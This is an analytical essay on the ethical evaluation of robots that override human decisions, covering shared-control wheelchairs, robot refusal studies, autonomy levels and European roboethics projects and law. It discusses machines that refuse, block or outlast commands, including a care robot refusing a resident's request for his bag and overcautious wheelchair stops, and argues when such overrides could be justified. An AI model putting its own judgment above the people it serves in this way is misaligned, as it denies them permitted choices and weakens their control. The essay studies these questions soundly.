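# Ethical evaluation of autonomous robots with authority to override human decisions

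## What it means for a robot to override a person

The Strutt ev1c is a powered wheelchair that can stop while its user is still telling it to go. At the IFA electronics fair in 2026, the company's staff invited a journalist to drive at them at full speed. According to his TechRadar article, *I rode in a self-driving powered wheelchair that avoids obstacles and people* (2026), the chair slowed smoothly and stopped a few inches short of them. In another mode, it steered around a person and returned to its original line while he kept pushing the control straight ahead.

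A robot overrides a person when it refuses, blocks or reverses what that person has decided. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines robots as physical machines that move and exert force on the world, so autonomous cars and aircraft count. A robot has override authority when its designers or deployers permit it to override people in stated circumstances. Ethically evaluating such a robot means trying to judge, before people come to depend on it, whether it should have that authority and whether it uses it well.

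Manuals, laws and engineers often use "override" for the opposite act, in which a person cancels or stops what the machine is doing. "Countermand" is a clearer word for that act.

### Four forms of override

The simplest way for a robot to override a person is to refuse a command. In *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, Briggs and Scheutz (2015) ordered a Nao, a small humanoid robot, to walk forward off the edge of a surface. The robot refused, explaining that its sonar had found no support ahead. When they repeated the order, it refused on the basis of its rules, which classify an action as unsafe if it might harm anyone, including the robot, and allow the robot to decline an unsafe action even when a superior orders it. The robot adopts a goal φ when it has an obligation to do φ and no permission to leave φ undone, written obl(φ) ∧ ¬per(¬φ). Because walking off the edge was unsafe, the robot had permission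 not to do it. The person then promised to catch the robot, which counted as an exception to the rule, and the Nao walked forward.

A robot's refusal overrides a person only if the robot could have carried out the order. Briggs and Scheutz list five conditions for accepting an order: the robot knows how to do it, is physically able to, is free to do it now, is obliged to by its role, and would break no norm by doing it. A robot with an empty battery fails the second condition and overrides nobody, because it cannot do what the person decided. The Nao's refusal was an override because it was able to walk.

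A robot can also block a person's action physically, or replace it with another. *A Minimal, Deterministic Approach to Shared Control for Safe Powered Wheelchair Driving* (Loke, Goh and colleagues) describes LUCI, an accessory that adds sensors and a computer to a powered wheelchair. LUCI treats the joystick's position as a point in a circle, where the direction gives the heading and the distance from the centre gives the speed. It divides both the circle and the chair's surroundings into eight zones. Ten times a second, it computes a limit for each zone on the command it will pass to the wheelchair's controls. On a clear floor, it passes on the user's command unchanged. Near a kerb or a wall, it lowers the limit, and pushing the joystick beyond that limit has no further effect.

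Loke and colleagues added a layer called REACT, which goes further than capping. When the user's command exceeds the cap and the cap has dropped far enough, REACT compares 21 alternative headings in a 120-degree cone around the user's chosen heading and steers the chair along the one that scores best, so the chair can go somewhat left when the user pushes forward.

Refusing and blocking are hard to tell apart when the robot is a handheld tool. *Rebellion and Disobedience as Useful Tools in Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2022) describes a handheld robot for laying coloured tiles in a pattern. When the user reached for one black tile too many, the robot would not pick it up and pointed at the red stack instead.

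Continuing after an order to stop is different, because the person has noticed the disagreement and objected. The best-known case is the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX, which could push the nose down again seconds after the pilots had trimmed it back up. LUCI does something similar but much milder. Its user can suspend its protection by pressing a button, but according to the maker's safety report in Mobility Management (2021), a trade magazine, the protection resumes after 20 seconds, whether or not the user has finished the manoeuvre. The user can press again, so this is hardly defiance. Still, a suspension that expires gives the user less control than one that lasts until the user ends it, and an evaluator should ask which kind a robot offers.

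In the remaining form of override, the person keeps the right to intervene but cannot use it effectively, which can happen when the robot acts too quickly. REACT issues a new command every 25 milliseconds, faster than anyone can press a button, so the user can countermand only the corrections still to come. This matters little with a slow wheelchair, but it would matter a great deal with a machine whose first correction was irreversible.

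Distance can prevent a person from stopping a robot in time. NASA's Perseverance rover drives itself over stretches of Mars, and a radio signal from Earth takes roughly 3 to 22 minutes to reach it, so an order to stop for a visible hazard would arrive long after the rover had reached it. Limited attention can also prevent people from intervening. UK-RAS Network's *Ethical Issues for Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (2019) describes a scenario in which ships' captains move ashore and monitor vessels from a remote centre. One captain per ship would probably cost too much, so each would watch several at once. The white paper applies the principle that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do, so a captain who has lost track of a ship cannot have a duty to save it. Meaningful human control is the requirement that people keep enough understanding of and influence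 over a machine to answer for what it does.

### Ability, permission and working unsupervised

Discussions of robot autonomy often conflate the ability to override a person, permission to do so, and working without supervision, though each can easily occur without the others.

During the 20 seconds after its user presses the button, LUCI still has the sensors and circuits it needs to stop the chair, but it doesn't have permission to do so. The same safety report in Mobility Management (2021) warns that the sensors may register mud, snow, water or sand as firm ground. LUCI may therefore fail to stop a user at the edge of a pond even when it has permission to.

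A robot can work unsupervised without overriding anyone. Alaieri and Vellino, in *Ethical Decision Making in Robots*, treat a robot's decision-making as autonomous if it can operate without external intervention. The ev1c meets that description when it drives itself across a mapped home to a saved spot by the bed, but it is going where its user asked to go, so it overrides no one's decision. The chair overrode its user at the trade fair when it had the least independence, in manual mode with the user's hand on the control the whole time.

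A machine may be able to disobey a person without being able to determine what happens. A household robot can refuse to fetch a ladder, for example, but its owner can still go and get it. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026) makes this distinction with a model of a leader who gives instructions and a follower who may disobey them. ("Intelligent disobedience" is the guide-dog trainers' term for teaching a dog to refuse an unsafe command.) The follower in the model can disobey to good effect without final control over whether the action goes ahead, provided a safe path to the goal exists and the surroundings do not change.

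### Loops, levels and who prevails

Engineers commonly describe human supervision by where the person stands relative to a loop of sensing, deciding and acting. A person is in the loop if the robot waits for their input or approval before it acts. They are on the loop if the robot acts by itself while they watch and may step in, and out of the loop if it acts without their input, approval or supervision.

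These terms describe who starts an action and who watches it, but not whose decision stands when the person and the robot disagree. LUCI can reduce a user's command to zero, even though the user is in the loop by any ordinary reading, because the chair moves only when the user commands it.

Numbered levels of autonomy have the same gap. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) adapts the levels used for self-driving vehicles into a general scale and describes what disobedience would look like at each level.

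| Level | What the machine does | Mirsky's example | Disobedience at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Follows a fixed program | Factory arm repeating set motions | None, though a misread instruction can look like it |
| L1 | Supports what a person does | Grammar checker | Help nobody asked for, which the person may reject |
| L2 | Handles well-defined sub-tasks alone | Robot vacuum cleaner | Ignoring the person's input |
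| L3 | Acts alone in some conditions and hands back control | Surgical robot that sutures a wound | Taking control from the person for a limited time |
| L4 | Acts alone throughout, but people can countermand it | Warehouse robot in a fenced area | Breaking its constraints, such as leaving the fence to carry explosives away from a fire |
| L5 | Acts alone in all conditions | System that runs a farm's planting and harvest | Rejecting its mission as a whole |

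In Mirsky's examples, a higher level on the scale does not mean more power over people. A guide dog that refuses to step into the road gets its way, and Mirsky places that refusal at level 2. The warehouse robot at level 4 has far more independence, but a supervisor can redirect it at will.

If the button were removed from a LUCI chair, the sensors, the caps and the division of labour between user and machine would stay the same, so the chair would keep its level, probably 2. But the user would now lose a dispute at a kerb that they would have won before. The maker's report promises that the user "always wins in a disagreement", and that promise depends on one button, which does not affect the chair's level on the scale.

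A robot's authority to override a person can also depend on its reason for refusing, so one care robot might have the final say over some orders but not others. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) sort refusals by reason and ask which ones a user should be able to overrule. If the order endangers bystanders, the user should not be able to overrule the robot, because the bystanders have not consented to the risk. If the order is illegal or unethical, the user may insist only if they understand the violation and accept liability. If the order would damage the machine or waste its time, the user may insist in an emergency.

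When the danger is only to the user, as with the wheelchair, Slavkovik and colleagues seem to give conflicting answers. In their summary table, the user may insist. But they also hold that a blind person should have no such choice when ordering a robot guide dog forward as a driver runs a red light. The difference may be knowledge. The handler cannot see the car and so has not really accepted the risk, whereas a wheelchair user may be looking straight at the kerb. The conflict is not a serious flaw in a position paper with imagined examples, but it suggests that who should prevail must be settled case by case rather than by level.

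### Why a safety test is not enough

A safety test measures whether a robot injures people, how badly and how often. An ethical evaluation has to measure this too, but a robot can wrong someone without injuring anyone. For example, a wheelchair that never moved would score very well on a test that counted only collisions and falls, even though its user couldn't go anywhere.

Several lists of moral concerns separate physical harm from other wrongs. UK-RAS Network lists safety as one of seven concerns, alongside bias, deception, employment, opacity, oversight and privacy. Alaieri and Vellino cite ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, in which "do not deprive of freedom" is separate from "do not cause pain" and "do not disable". HRI Value Compass' *Agency*, a guide to values in human-robot interaction, says designers should never let a robot physically constrain or force its user.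 It reports that people asked to choose rules for care robots rejected physical restraint outright but accepted repeated reminders to take medication.

Taken literally, the ban on constraint would condemn every wheelchair that stops at a kerb, which seems too strong, at least where the user chose the feature and can switch it off. But a safety test can miss serious constraint, as a care-home scenario in *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023) shows. A resident, Mohammed, wants to relax and tells the robot to fetch his bag, which may contain cigarettes. The proposed robot infers that he wants to smoke, checks this against its standing goals, which include keeping people safe, and overrides the request. Nobody gets hurt, and his health may benefit. But Mohammed is an adult asking for his own bag, and if he cannot get it himself, the refusal amounts to confiscation. Worse, the design treats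 his insistence on the bag as evidence that he wants a cigarette, so the more he insists, the stronger the robot's grounds for refusing.

In driving tests of the wheelchair system LUCI, its maker found a false-positive rate of about 4%, according to Mobility Management's *LUCI In The Real World* (2021). A false positive was an intervention that would make an experienced user reach for the override button when there was no valid obstacle. Better sensors can lower that rate. But the maker also lists situations where the obstacle is real and the user has good reason to touch it, such as pushing something open with the footplate, pulling in close to a van's dashboard, or jamming the chair against a surface to make a safe transfer. Stopping the user in these situations is a wrongful override, because the person's decision should have stood even though the sensors were right. A count of sensor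 errors would not include it.

The maker's central safety claim, reported in Mobility Management's *LUCI Safety Report* (2021), is that the worst failure leaves the user with a wheelchair no more dangerous than one without LUCI. That may well be true, but the claim is only about danger and doesn't address the complaint of a user whose chair repeatedly stops them short of their own table.

### Judging the makers, or giving the machine morals

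The term "ethics for robots" covers two projects. One treats robots as things that people make and use, and judges the people. The other, machine ethics, tries to build moral rules or moral reasoning into the robot itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a distinction between systems as objects and systems as subjects. Alaieri and Vellino's work falls mostly within machine ethics. They distinguish programming moral rules into a robot in advance from letting it learn what is right from examples and experience. They argue that learned behaviour is harder to predict and explain, and so harder to trust.

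An evaluator who must approve or refuse a robot's release is doing ethical evaluation, even when the robot contains some machine ethics, such as the Nao's rule that possible harm to itself justifies refusing an order. The people who wrote that rule and the people who would deploy it should decide whether it applies in somebody's home.

The question arises even for a system like REACT, which has no rules about freedom or harm. It scores each candidate heading on its safety and its closeness to the user's chosen heading, and Loke and colleagues set the two weights. With their settings, departing from the user's heading can change a score by at most about 52 points, while safety can change it by up to 125. They note that this favours safety over fidelity to the user and can redirect the chair more aggressively. The two weights determine how much a disabled person's steering counts against the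 machine's estimate of risk, and the people who set them have to defend that choice.

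## What European roboethics projects recommended

In the mid-2000s, European researchers began to work out what designers, makers and users of robots owe to other people. Public money paid for most of this work. Several projects gave advice relevant to robots that can override people, though none took such robots as its main subject. Parts of that advice later appeared in European law.

### The EURON Roboethics Roadmap

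In 2005 the European Robotics Research Network (EURON), an EU-funded network of researchers, funded a project to map the ethical problems of robotics. More than 50 people from the sciences and humanities contributed, and the group met in Genoa from 27 February to 3 March 2006. The *EURON Roboethics Roadmap* (Veruggio, 2006) covers robots by type, from household servants to surgical and military robots, and gives benefits, problems and recommendations for each.

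Veruggio looked only about ten years ahead. He thought it premature to discuss whether robots might become conscious or deserve respect, and he examined the ethics of the people around the robot rather than any the robot might have. He also said the roadmap was not a declaration of principles, because the participants in Genoa had no authority to issue one. Its recommendations could therefore work only by persuading people.

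The recommendations most relevant to robots that can override human decisions are those for commercial robots. The contributors wanted standards committees to consider international rules for these robots. They recommended that operators be able to limit a robot's autonomy whenever nobody can guarantee that it will behave correctly. Each robot should also carry a recorder like an aircraft's black box and an identification number like a car's.

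Outside a factory, hardly anyone can guarantee that a robot will behave correctly, so on a strict reading of the rule, the operator should always be able to limit it. That would help a wheelchair user who wants to override an over-cautious stop. It would help the care-home resident whose robot will not fetch his bag much less, because the operator there is presumably the home. When one party runs a robot and another depends on it, a rule that protects "the operator" does not settle whose decision should stand.

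### How ETHICBOTS chose its problems

ETHICBOTS ran from 2005 to 2008, and some of its members presented it at the Genoa meeting. The EU funded it through a research call on science and society, with a coordinator in Naples. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of funded research, it brought together philosophers, roboticists, psychologists and anthropologists to study how people combine with software agents, with robots that share their surroundings, and with bionic devices inside their bodies. The money was for workshops, training and publicity, not building robots. The project's stated aim was to shift attention "from limitation to encouragement, guidance, and promotion" of responsible research, but its advice on weapons was firm.

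*Techno-Ethical Case-Studies in Robotics, Bionics, and Related AI Agent Technologies* (Weber, Capurro and colleagues, 2008) covers the project's main examples, including learning robots, combat aircraft and ROBODOC, a robot for hip surgery. The same ten researchers also wrote *Ethically Motivated Recommendations for EU Policies and Regulations concerning Robotics* (2008) for policymakers.

The project's researchers could not study everything, so they used a triage based on imminence (how soon a problem will arise), novelty (whether it raises something that existing ethics and law have not dealt with) and social pervasiveness (how widely it will be felt). Robot personhood ranks low on imminence. Nagenborg, Capurro and colleagues (2008) set it aside in *Ethical Regulations on Robotics in Europe*, another product of the project, because even those who predict it place it in the distant future.

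A powered wheelchair that stops against its user's command would score high on imminence but low on pervasiveness, since few people use one. A wrong can be grave even if few people suffer it, but none of the triage's three criteria measures how grave it is. The triage is a reasonable way to decide what to research first, but an evaluator should not use it to decide which harms are tolerable.

ETHICBOTS examined both individual rights and effects on society. Nagenborg and colleagues began their analysis of rights with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which puts human dignity first and also protects privacy, bodily integrity and the independence of elderly and disabled people. However, the Charter mainly binds public authorities, and lawyers find it hard to determine how far it applies to private parties. An argument based on the Charter may therefore have more moral than legal force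 for a company that sells wheelchairs.

The example of replacing people with robots shows why the social analysis is also needed. Organisers of camel races in the United Arab Emirates and elsewhere replaced child jockeys with robots, and a United Nations committee on children's rights welcomed the change in Qatar. Judged only by the rights of the children involved, the change is plainly good. But Nagenborg and colleagues warn against a general policy of giving robots the jobs that are too inhumane for people, because rich countries could afford the robots while workers in poorer countries might still be expected to do the same jobs by hand. They call this inequality a "robotic divide".

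Nagenborg and colleagues suggest that nursing by care robots might need special justification, because a nurse may be one of the last people an old or ill person has left to talk to. If the robot can also refuse the patient's requests, replacing the nurse leaves the patient without the person they could have appealed to.

### Learning robots and the burden of proof

A robot that learns after its release may do things its makers neither programmed nor foresaw. ETHICBOTS did not condemn such robots as a class. Weber and colleagues advised assessing their risks case by case, taking extra care in unstructured environments, and fitting the robots with a black box.

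Elementary statistics helps explain the second piece of advice. Suppose testers draw n situations at random, independently of one another, from those that the robot will meet in use. The robot makes mistakes in a fraction p̂ of them, and its true error rate is p. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that the test misleads the testers by a margin of ε or more:

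P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

With 1,000 situations and a margin of five percentage points, the chance is at most about 1.3%. This is reassuring only if the robot keeps meeting the same mix of situations and behaving as it did in the test. A warehouse with marked lanes might meet the first condition fairly well, but a busy pavement probably doesn't. A robot that keeps learning breaks the second condition wherever it works. Running more tests in the warehouse would not help with the pavement, because the formula applies only to the setting where the robot was tested.

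When a learning robot causes harm, Nagenborg and colleagues would place the burden of proof on its keeper, who would have to prove her innocence. They took this idea from a 2001 study by Christaller and colleagues. The keeper could clear herself by showing, for example, that she had followed the producer's operating instructions, in which case the producer would be responsible for the damage. Nagenborg and colleagues did not accept the difficulty of attributing responsibility as a reason to stop trying.

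This rule lets an injured stranger get compensation without having to examine the robot's software. It works less well when the keeper is also the person whom the robot overrides. If a powered wheelchair stopped in a doorway while its user was pushing the joystick forward, and somebody walking behind fell over it, the user would have to prove that she was not at fault for a stop she was trying to prevent. She could say that she had followed the instructions, but the evidence for this would be inside the chair.

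The rule also gives producers a reason to write defensive instructions. Warnings against mud, sand, snow and standing water may be accurate, but each one adds to what a user must show she avoided. An evaluator who relied on the ETHICBOTS rule would therefore have to ask whether an ordinary user could follow the manual.

Nagenborg and colleagues proposed that developers and producers set up an institution to examine the black box recordings after an accident. They saw this as part of "meta-regulation", where the law sets a framework and the industry decides within it what responsible development requires. They wanted rules stable enough for companies to plan around and flexible enough to cover machines nobody had yet imagined. One objection is that the industry would be investigating itself, and the institution's founders would usually benefit if it blamed the user.

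Nagenborg and colleagues also considered harm that a robot causes indirectly. Under German law, a dog's keeper can be responsible for a road accident if she fails to supervise the dog and it startles a driver. They thought similar rules could plausibly apply to robots, and that experts should investigate above all cases in which the user behaved properly but still could not control the robot well enough. Christaller and colleagues had doubted whether the law on animals was a good model, but Nagenborg and colleagues replied that national rules on dogs had since become much more detailed. The comparison is weaker because a robot, unlike a dog, has a manufacturer who can change its behaviour overnight, though neither side needed to discuss this in 2008.

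### Robots that everyday users cannot fully control

ETHICBOTS advised careful monitoring of robots used by people who have had no training and cannot fully control them, unlike trained operators such as surgeons or pilots. The advice is sound, but it does not specify who should do the monitoring or what they would have to find before taking the robot away.

Nagenborg and colleagues are more specific about what users should know. They point to the EU's Machinery Directive of 2006, which required makers to design for "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as proper use, and to write instructions suited to the general education of non-professional operators. They add that a robot should give people enough information to foresee its behaviour. For example, a wheelchair that overrides its user might signal before it brakes, early enough for the user to change course. Bystanders, who will not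 have read the instructions, also need to know what to expect.

Nagenborg and colleagues also ask whether the duty to build in protection against injury should extend to other fundamental rights, such as privacy. They do not extend it to freedom of movement themselves, but that would be a natural next step. A wheelchair's designers would then have to treat an unnecessary stop as a hazard to design out, alongside collisions and falls.

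A robot can escape scrutiny through its classification. Nagenborg and colleagues report a complaint by Baxter and colleagues (2004) about the EU's definition of a medical device at the time. A company could avoid the cost of meeting medical standards by arguing that healthy people also used its product, so it was not primarily intended for treating illness or disability. The people who depended on the product most would then get a machine that was not designed for them. Nagenborg and colleagues worried mainly about service robots in nursing.

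### Combat aircraft

For unmanned combat aircraft, Weber and colleagues recommended arms control and possibly a moratorium, meaning a halt to development or use until states agree on rules. This is much stricter than the advice on learning robots. The difference makes sense because monitoring is less useful for armed aircraft. A household robot's mistakes are often small enough that people can notice them and correct the design. When an aircraft attacks the wrong people, correcting it later does not help them, and distance or speed may have prevented anyone from countermanding the attack.

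European law also provided fewer rules for military robots. The Machinery Directive excluded weapons and machines designed for military or police purposes. Robots designed for military use were on the EU's common list of military goods, so member states had to consider human rights in the destination country before approving an export. But export controls govern who may buy a weapon and have little effect on how the buyer uses it.

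It was also unclear whether existing treaties applied. Nagenborg and colleagues discuss the SM-70, an automatic gun that East Germany mounted on its border fence. Germany's Federal Court of Justice repeatedly condemned such devices as grave violations of human rights. But the SM-70 fired blindly, much like the landmines that treaties already restricted. A robot with cameras, such as the armed sentries that South Korea planned for its northern border, does not fire blindly, and its supporters could argue that it would do the job better than a human guard. Nagenborg and colleagues thought that states needed to clarify whether the treaties on mines covered such robots.

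The best argument for a moratorium is that states find it easier to give up a weapon they do not yet rely on. A common argument against it is that inspectors would struggle to verify it. The same aircraft can fly under remote control one day and select its own targets the next, and the only difference may be its software. This objection seems stronger against a ban on development than against a ban on use, because investigators can sometimes reconstruct what a weapon did.

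Robots record video and other data that could show whether soldiers obeyed international law, but Nagenborg and colleagues note that these recordings also create new opportunities for manipulation. The side with the robots would hold most of the recordings. This also weakens the case for the black box in civilian life, unless someone other than the manufacturer can read it.

### What the ETHICBOTS advice implies about overriding people

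Nagenborg and colleagues do not discuss robots overriding human decisions as a separate topic, so readers have to infer the project's position from its advice on related questions. They come closest when they discuss the intuition that only humans should make grave decisions. They note that courts have not always agreed with it. In 1975 and 1981, US courts held that a pilot who fails to use the autopilot in a crisis may be acting negligently.

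These rulings show that a person can have a duty to hand a decision to a machine, but not that the machine may take the decision without being given it. The courts criticised pilots for a choice that was still theirs to make, whereas the pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX had to fight a correction that its software made without their asking. Justifying an override requires a further argument, perhaps that the person cannot choose in time or that the danger falls on others.

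The project's firmest limit on what a machine may do draws on a February 2006 ruling by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which struck down a law that allowed the state to shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court reasoned that the state would be treating the innocent passengers as mere objects by using their deaths to save others. Nagenborg and colleagues conclude that no law may settle in advance that a few people should die for the sake of many, or many for the sake of a few. They are critical of the trolley problem, in which a driver must choose whether to kill one worker or five, and say that designers should do everything possible to prevent such situations.

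On this view, a carmaker could not program a car to override its driver's steering and hit one uninvolved pedestrian to spare five. The analogy is imperfect because the court was judging a state that would knowingly kill identifiable people. A carmaker who chooses a braking rule years earlier may be lowering everyone's risk, including that of the person the car eventually hits. The ruling therefore counts strongly against a rule that selects whom to hit, but much less clearly against a rule under which people are sometimes hit.

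Nagenborg and colleagues accept that robots may have to follow norms, especially for people's safety, but they distinguish whether a robot conforms to a norm from whether the norm is appropriate, which designers easily confuse. A care robot that refuses to fetch cigarettes may be enforcing the home's rules correctly, but the rules may still be too strict for an adult in his own room.

So ETHICBOTS would probably allow some overrides for safety, provided that people could foresee the robot's behaviour and somebody answered for it. This position has a gap, because the keeper has to prove her innocence and the black box is examined only after somebody has suffered damage. A wheelchair that overrides its user ten times a day by not approaching the table causes no such damage, so nobody would ever examine its black box.

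### RoboLaw and EPINET

The Sant'Anna School in Pisa led RoboLaw, an EU-funded project that ran from 2012 to 2014 and studied how the law should treat new robots. PT-AI's bibliography *Policy Documents & Institutions* lists the project's main result as *Guidelines on Regulating Robotics*, by Erica Palmerini and colleagues, dated 22 September 2014. The researchers thought "robot" too broad a category for a single set of rules, so they examined self-driving cars, surgical robots, prostheses and care robots separately.

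RoboLaw contributes to the question of overriding mainly by treating liability as an incentive. A company that must pay for the harm its robot causes will try to make the robot safer, but if its liability is too high, it may delay a machine that would have saved lives. The same reasoning applies to how readily a robot overrides its user. If a wheelchair maker had to pay whenever its chair failed to stop at a drop, but never when the chair stopped for no good reason, it would have an incentive to make the chair stop too often. A law that compensates only injuries therefore encourages wrongful overrides, even if legislators don't intend it to.

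The EU also funded EPINET, which researchers at the University of Bergen coordinated from 2012 to 2015. It studied how experts assess emerging technologies, including autonomous robots. Its researchers worked with the networks of engineers, lawyers and officials shaping each technology. They focused more on how these people had come to treat robot autonomy as a goal than on writing instructions for designers.

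De Pagter (2023), who studies the rise of ethics in EU policy on robotics and AI, argues that narratives drive the arguments and justifications for new policies. This idea is less practical than a black box, but an evaluator can use it. For example, if everyone in a meeting already assumes that care robots will act on their own, they are likely to discuss how to make the robots' refusals polite or well documented, and may never ask whether the robots should be able to refuse at all.

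### The European Parliament's 2017 resolution

On 16 February 2017, the European Parliament adopted a resolution on civil law rules on robotics by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. Parliament asked the European Commission to propose legislation, though the Commission could decline. Members considered it essential that humans keep control over intelligent machines at all times. For surgical robots, they wanted a human surgeon to keep making the final decision on carrying out a treatment.

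A robot that overrides people seems to break the first of these demands, at least if "control" means that people win every disagreement. If it means that people set the limits of the robot's authority beforehand and can change them later, a wheelchair can stop its user at a drop and still be under human control. The resolution does not specify which meaning applies. This matters a great deal to the wheelchair user, because under the second meaning the people in control might be the manufacturer's engineers.

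Members attached a more concrete code of conduct. Designers should provide obvious ways to switch a robot off, so far as this is consistent with reasonable design objectives, and should let users undo the robot's last action or series of actions. Reversibility is a useful test for overrides because a user can usually undo a wheelchair's stop by backing up and trying again, but nobody can undo an incision. The off switch is less straightforward because, when a robot's override protects bystanders, switching the robot off can endanger them. The phrase "reasonable design objectives" leaves the designer to decide whether that matters.

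The resolution also called for advanced robots to have black boxes that record the logic behind their decisions. Members suggested that a trainer's responsibility should increase with the robot's ability to learn and the length of its training. They asked the Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots a special legal status as "electronic persons" who would compensate for any damage they caused. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter in 2018. One common worry was that manufacturers could use this status to shift their own liability to a machine.

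### Where the projects agree and what reached the law

Veruggio's roadmap, ETHICBOTS and the Parliament all recommended that robots carry recorders, and all assigned people duties that a robot's autonomy does not cancel. These recommendations may be right, but the agreement is weaker evidence for them because the projects were not independent. ETHICBOTS took its rule on the burden of proof from Christaller, one of the ten people who wrote its recommendations, and Pericle Salvini wrote for both ETHICBOTS and RoboLaw.

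The *Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* (2025) also focuses on human responsibility. It grew out of a 2023 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. One of the organisers was Marija Slavkovik, who also worked on the 2026 proposal for deciding which of a robot's refusals a user may overrule. The roadmap uses "responsible" to describe the people and institutions that develop, deploy and regulate robots, not the robots themselves. This is much closer to Veruggio's position in 2006 than to the Parliament's idea of electronic persons.

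Several pieces of the earlier advice have counterparts in later law:

| Advice | Who gave it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Record what the robot does | EURON, ETHICBOTS, Parliament | EU law requires event recorders in new cars, and the AI Act of 2024 requires logs from high-risk systems |
| Let people limit or stop the robot | EURON, Parliament | The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including a means of stopping them |
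| Make the keeper prove her innocence | ETHICBOTS | EU lawmakers chose another route: the Product Liability Directive of 2024 makes it easier to prove a claim against a producer |
| Consider electronic personhood | Parliament | The Commission never proposed it |
| Control combat aircraft by treaty, or halt them for a time | ETHICBOTS | States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a treaty |

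The similarities in the table don't prove that the projects' recommendations influenced lawmakers. Aircraft carried black boxes long before anyone proposed them for robots, so lawmakers could have borrowed the idea from aviation.

The projects looked for ethical problems by type of robot and type of use, and a British technical standard takes a similar approach. PT-AI lists a 2014 proposal for a British guide to the ethical design of robots, and the British Standards Institution published the guide as BS 8611 in 2016. It gives designers a method for finding and reducing ethical risks. It is only guidance, so manufacturers can ignore it unless a regulator or customer insists on it.

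## Deciding whether the robot should have the authority

An evaluator has to ask whether a robot should override people at all before asking how well it does so. The evaluator should ask this about a particular person and a particular kind of decision, because authority over one decision does not justify authority over another. For example, a wheelchair that is allowed to stop its user at the edge of a railway platform should not be allowed to keep her indoors because it is raining.

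The example from here on is a hypothetical powered wheelchair that stops when its sensors detect a drop ahead, such as a kerb, stairs or a platform edge, even if its user is still pushing the joystick forward. One user is a competent adult who has driven wheelchairs for years. Another is a care-home resident with dementia, who is lucid on some days and on others believes she is in her childhood home. A bystander on the pavement is near the chair but has no other connection to it.

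Designers can defend an override by arguing that it protects the person overridden, that this person agreed to it beforehand, or that it protects someone else. Each defence has its own premises, and a designer who switches between them as convenient can justify almost any override.

### Protecting the person it overrides

A designer who wants the robot to stop someone for her own good has to show that she is about to suffer serious harm, that she does not know about the danger or cannot make a decision about it, that the override will prevent the harm, and that no gentler measure would. John Stuart Mill made a similar point in *On Liberty* (1859) with the example of a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, anyone may pull him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. If harm is possible but not certain, Mill thought others should warn him and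 then leave the choice to him.

The competent adult is like the man on the bridge if she has not seen the drop. If she can see the kerb and means to bump down it, the argument for stopping her fails, and holding her there is a wrongful override even if the chair might tip over.

Whether a gentler intervention would work depends partly on the design. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chair travels at 2 metres per second, detects a drop 1.5 metres ahead and needs 0.8 metres to stop. If it brakes as late as it can, it first travels 0.7 metres in 0.35 seconds, and hardly anyone could take in a warning and respond in that time. But suppose the chair immediately slows to 0.5 metres per second, braking equally hard. That takes 0.6 seconds and 0.75 metres, and the chair can then move forward for another 1.4 seconds before it has to brake fully. The user now has two seconds to notice the drop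 and insist on continuing. Slowing her down is still an override, but a much smaller one than stopping her, and the designers can no longer justify a full stop by saying that there was no time to ask.

Mill made an exception for people who are delirious or otherwise unable to reflect. The resident with dementia may see the stairs but think they lead to her mother's kitchen, so a warning would not help her much. But her diagnosis alone does not show that she cannot decide for herself. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires others to presume that an adult can decide, to judge her capacity for a particular decision at the time she has to make it, and not to infer incapacity merely from an unwise decision. She may be unable to decide about the stairs today but able to decide to sit by the front door. Drop sensors can detect the stairs but not whether she understands the danger,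 so someone who knows her has to judge that, and reassess it as her condition changes.

Doubts about a patient's judgement do not by themselves justify forcing her to accept treatment. *Can we program or train robots to be good?* (Sharkey, 2017) describes MedEthEx, a program that Susan and Michael Anderson's team trained on cases where people had already judged what a health worker should do when a patient refuses treatment. The program derived a rule that the worker should challenge the refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either do some harm or lose the patient a great benefit. Challenging a refusal means trying to change the patient's mind, which is a much milder step than treating her against her will. Applied to a wheelchair, the rule would give a designer good grounds for making the chair ask its user to confirm, but much weaker grounds for making it lock its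 wheels.

van Rysewyk and Pontier (2015), in *Machine Medical Ethics*, introduce a chapter by Johan Hoorn on whether a care robot should obey every command from a patient with advanced dementia. Hoorn proposes a seven-step test of responsibility, and it applies to the machine as well as the human. This seems right, because the patient's confusion weakens her claim to decide without showing that the robot's judgement is any better. A chair that mistakes a black doormat for a stairwell is confused too.

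None of this gives the chair any authority over the bystander. If it swerves away from a drop and into his path, it protects its user by endangering someone who had no part in the decision, so the swerve needs a separate justification.

### Protecting other people

Protecting others justifies an override only if the person's action would seriously endanger someone who has not accepted the risk, and the override would reduce the danger rather than move it onto someone else. The person need not be ignorant or confused. If the competent adult is about to drive into the bystander's legs, the chair may stop her even if she can see him and insists on going forward. Slavkovik and colleagues likewise proposed that a user should not be able to overrule a refusal that protects bystanders. The chair may stop the resident with dementia for the same reason, even though nobody would blame her.

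However, the bystander may have accepted the risk. For example, a physiotherapist might stand in front of the chair and beckon the user forward, close enough for the sensors to register her as an obstacle. She does not need protection from an exercise she is running.

A stop can also shift the danger to someone else instead of reducing it. If the chair stops halfway across a road because a pedestrian has stepped in front of it, the pedestrian is safer, but the user is left in the path of traffic.

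The main weakness of this argument is that "danger to others" can be interpreted very broadly. A user who falls off a kerb may need an ambulance that somebody else is waiting for, and her accident will distress her family. If such effects count, almost everything she does endangers somebody, and the argument for protecting others can be used to justify protecting her from herself without meeting Mill's conditions. One way to limit the argument is to ask whether a human attendant walking beside the chair would have the right to grab the handles. Most people would agree that the attendant could do so if she were about to hit a child, but not just because she might one day cost the health service some money.

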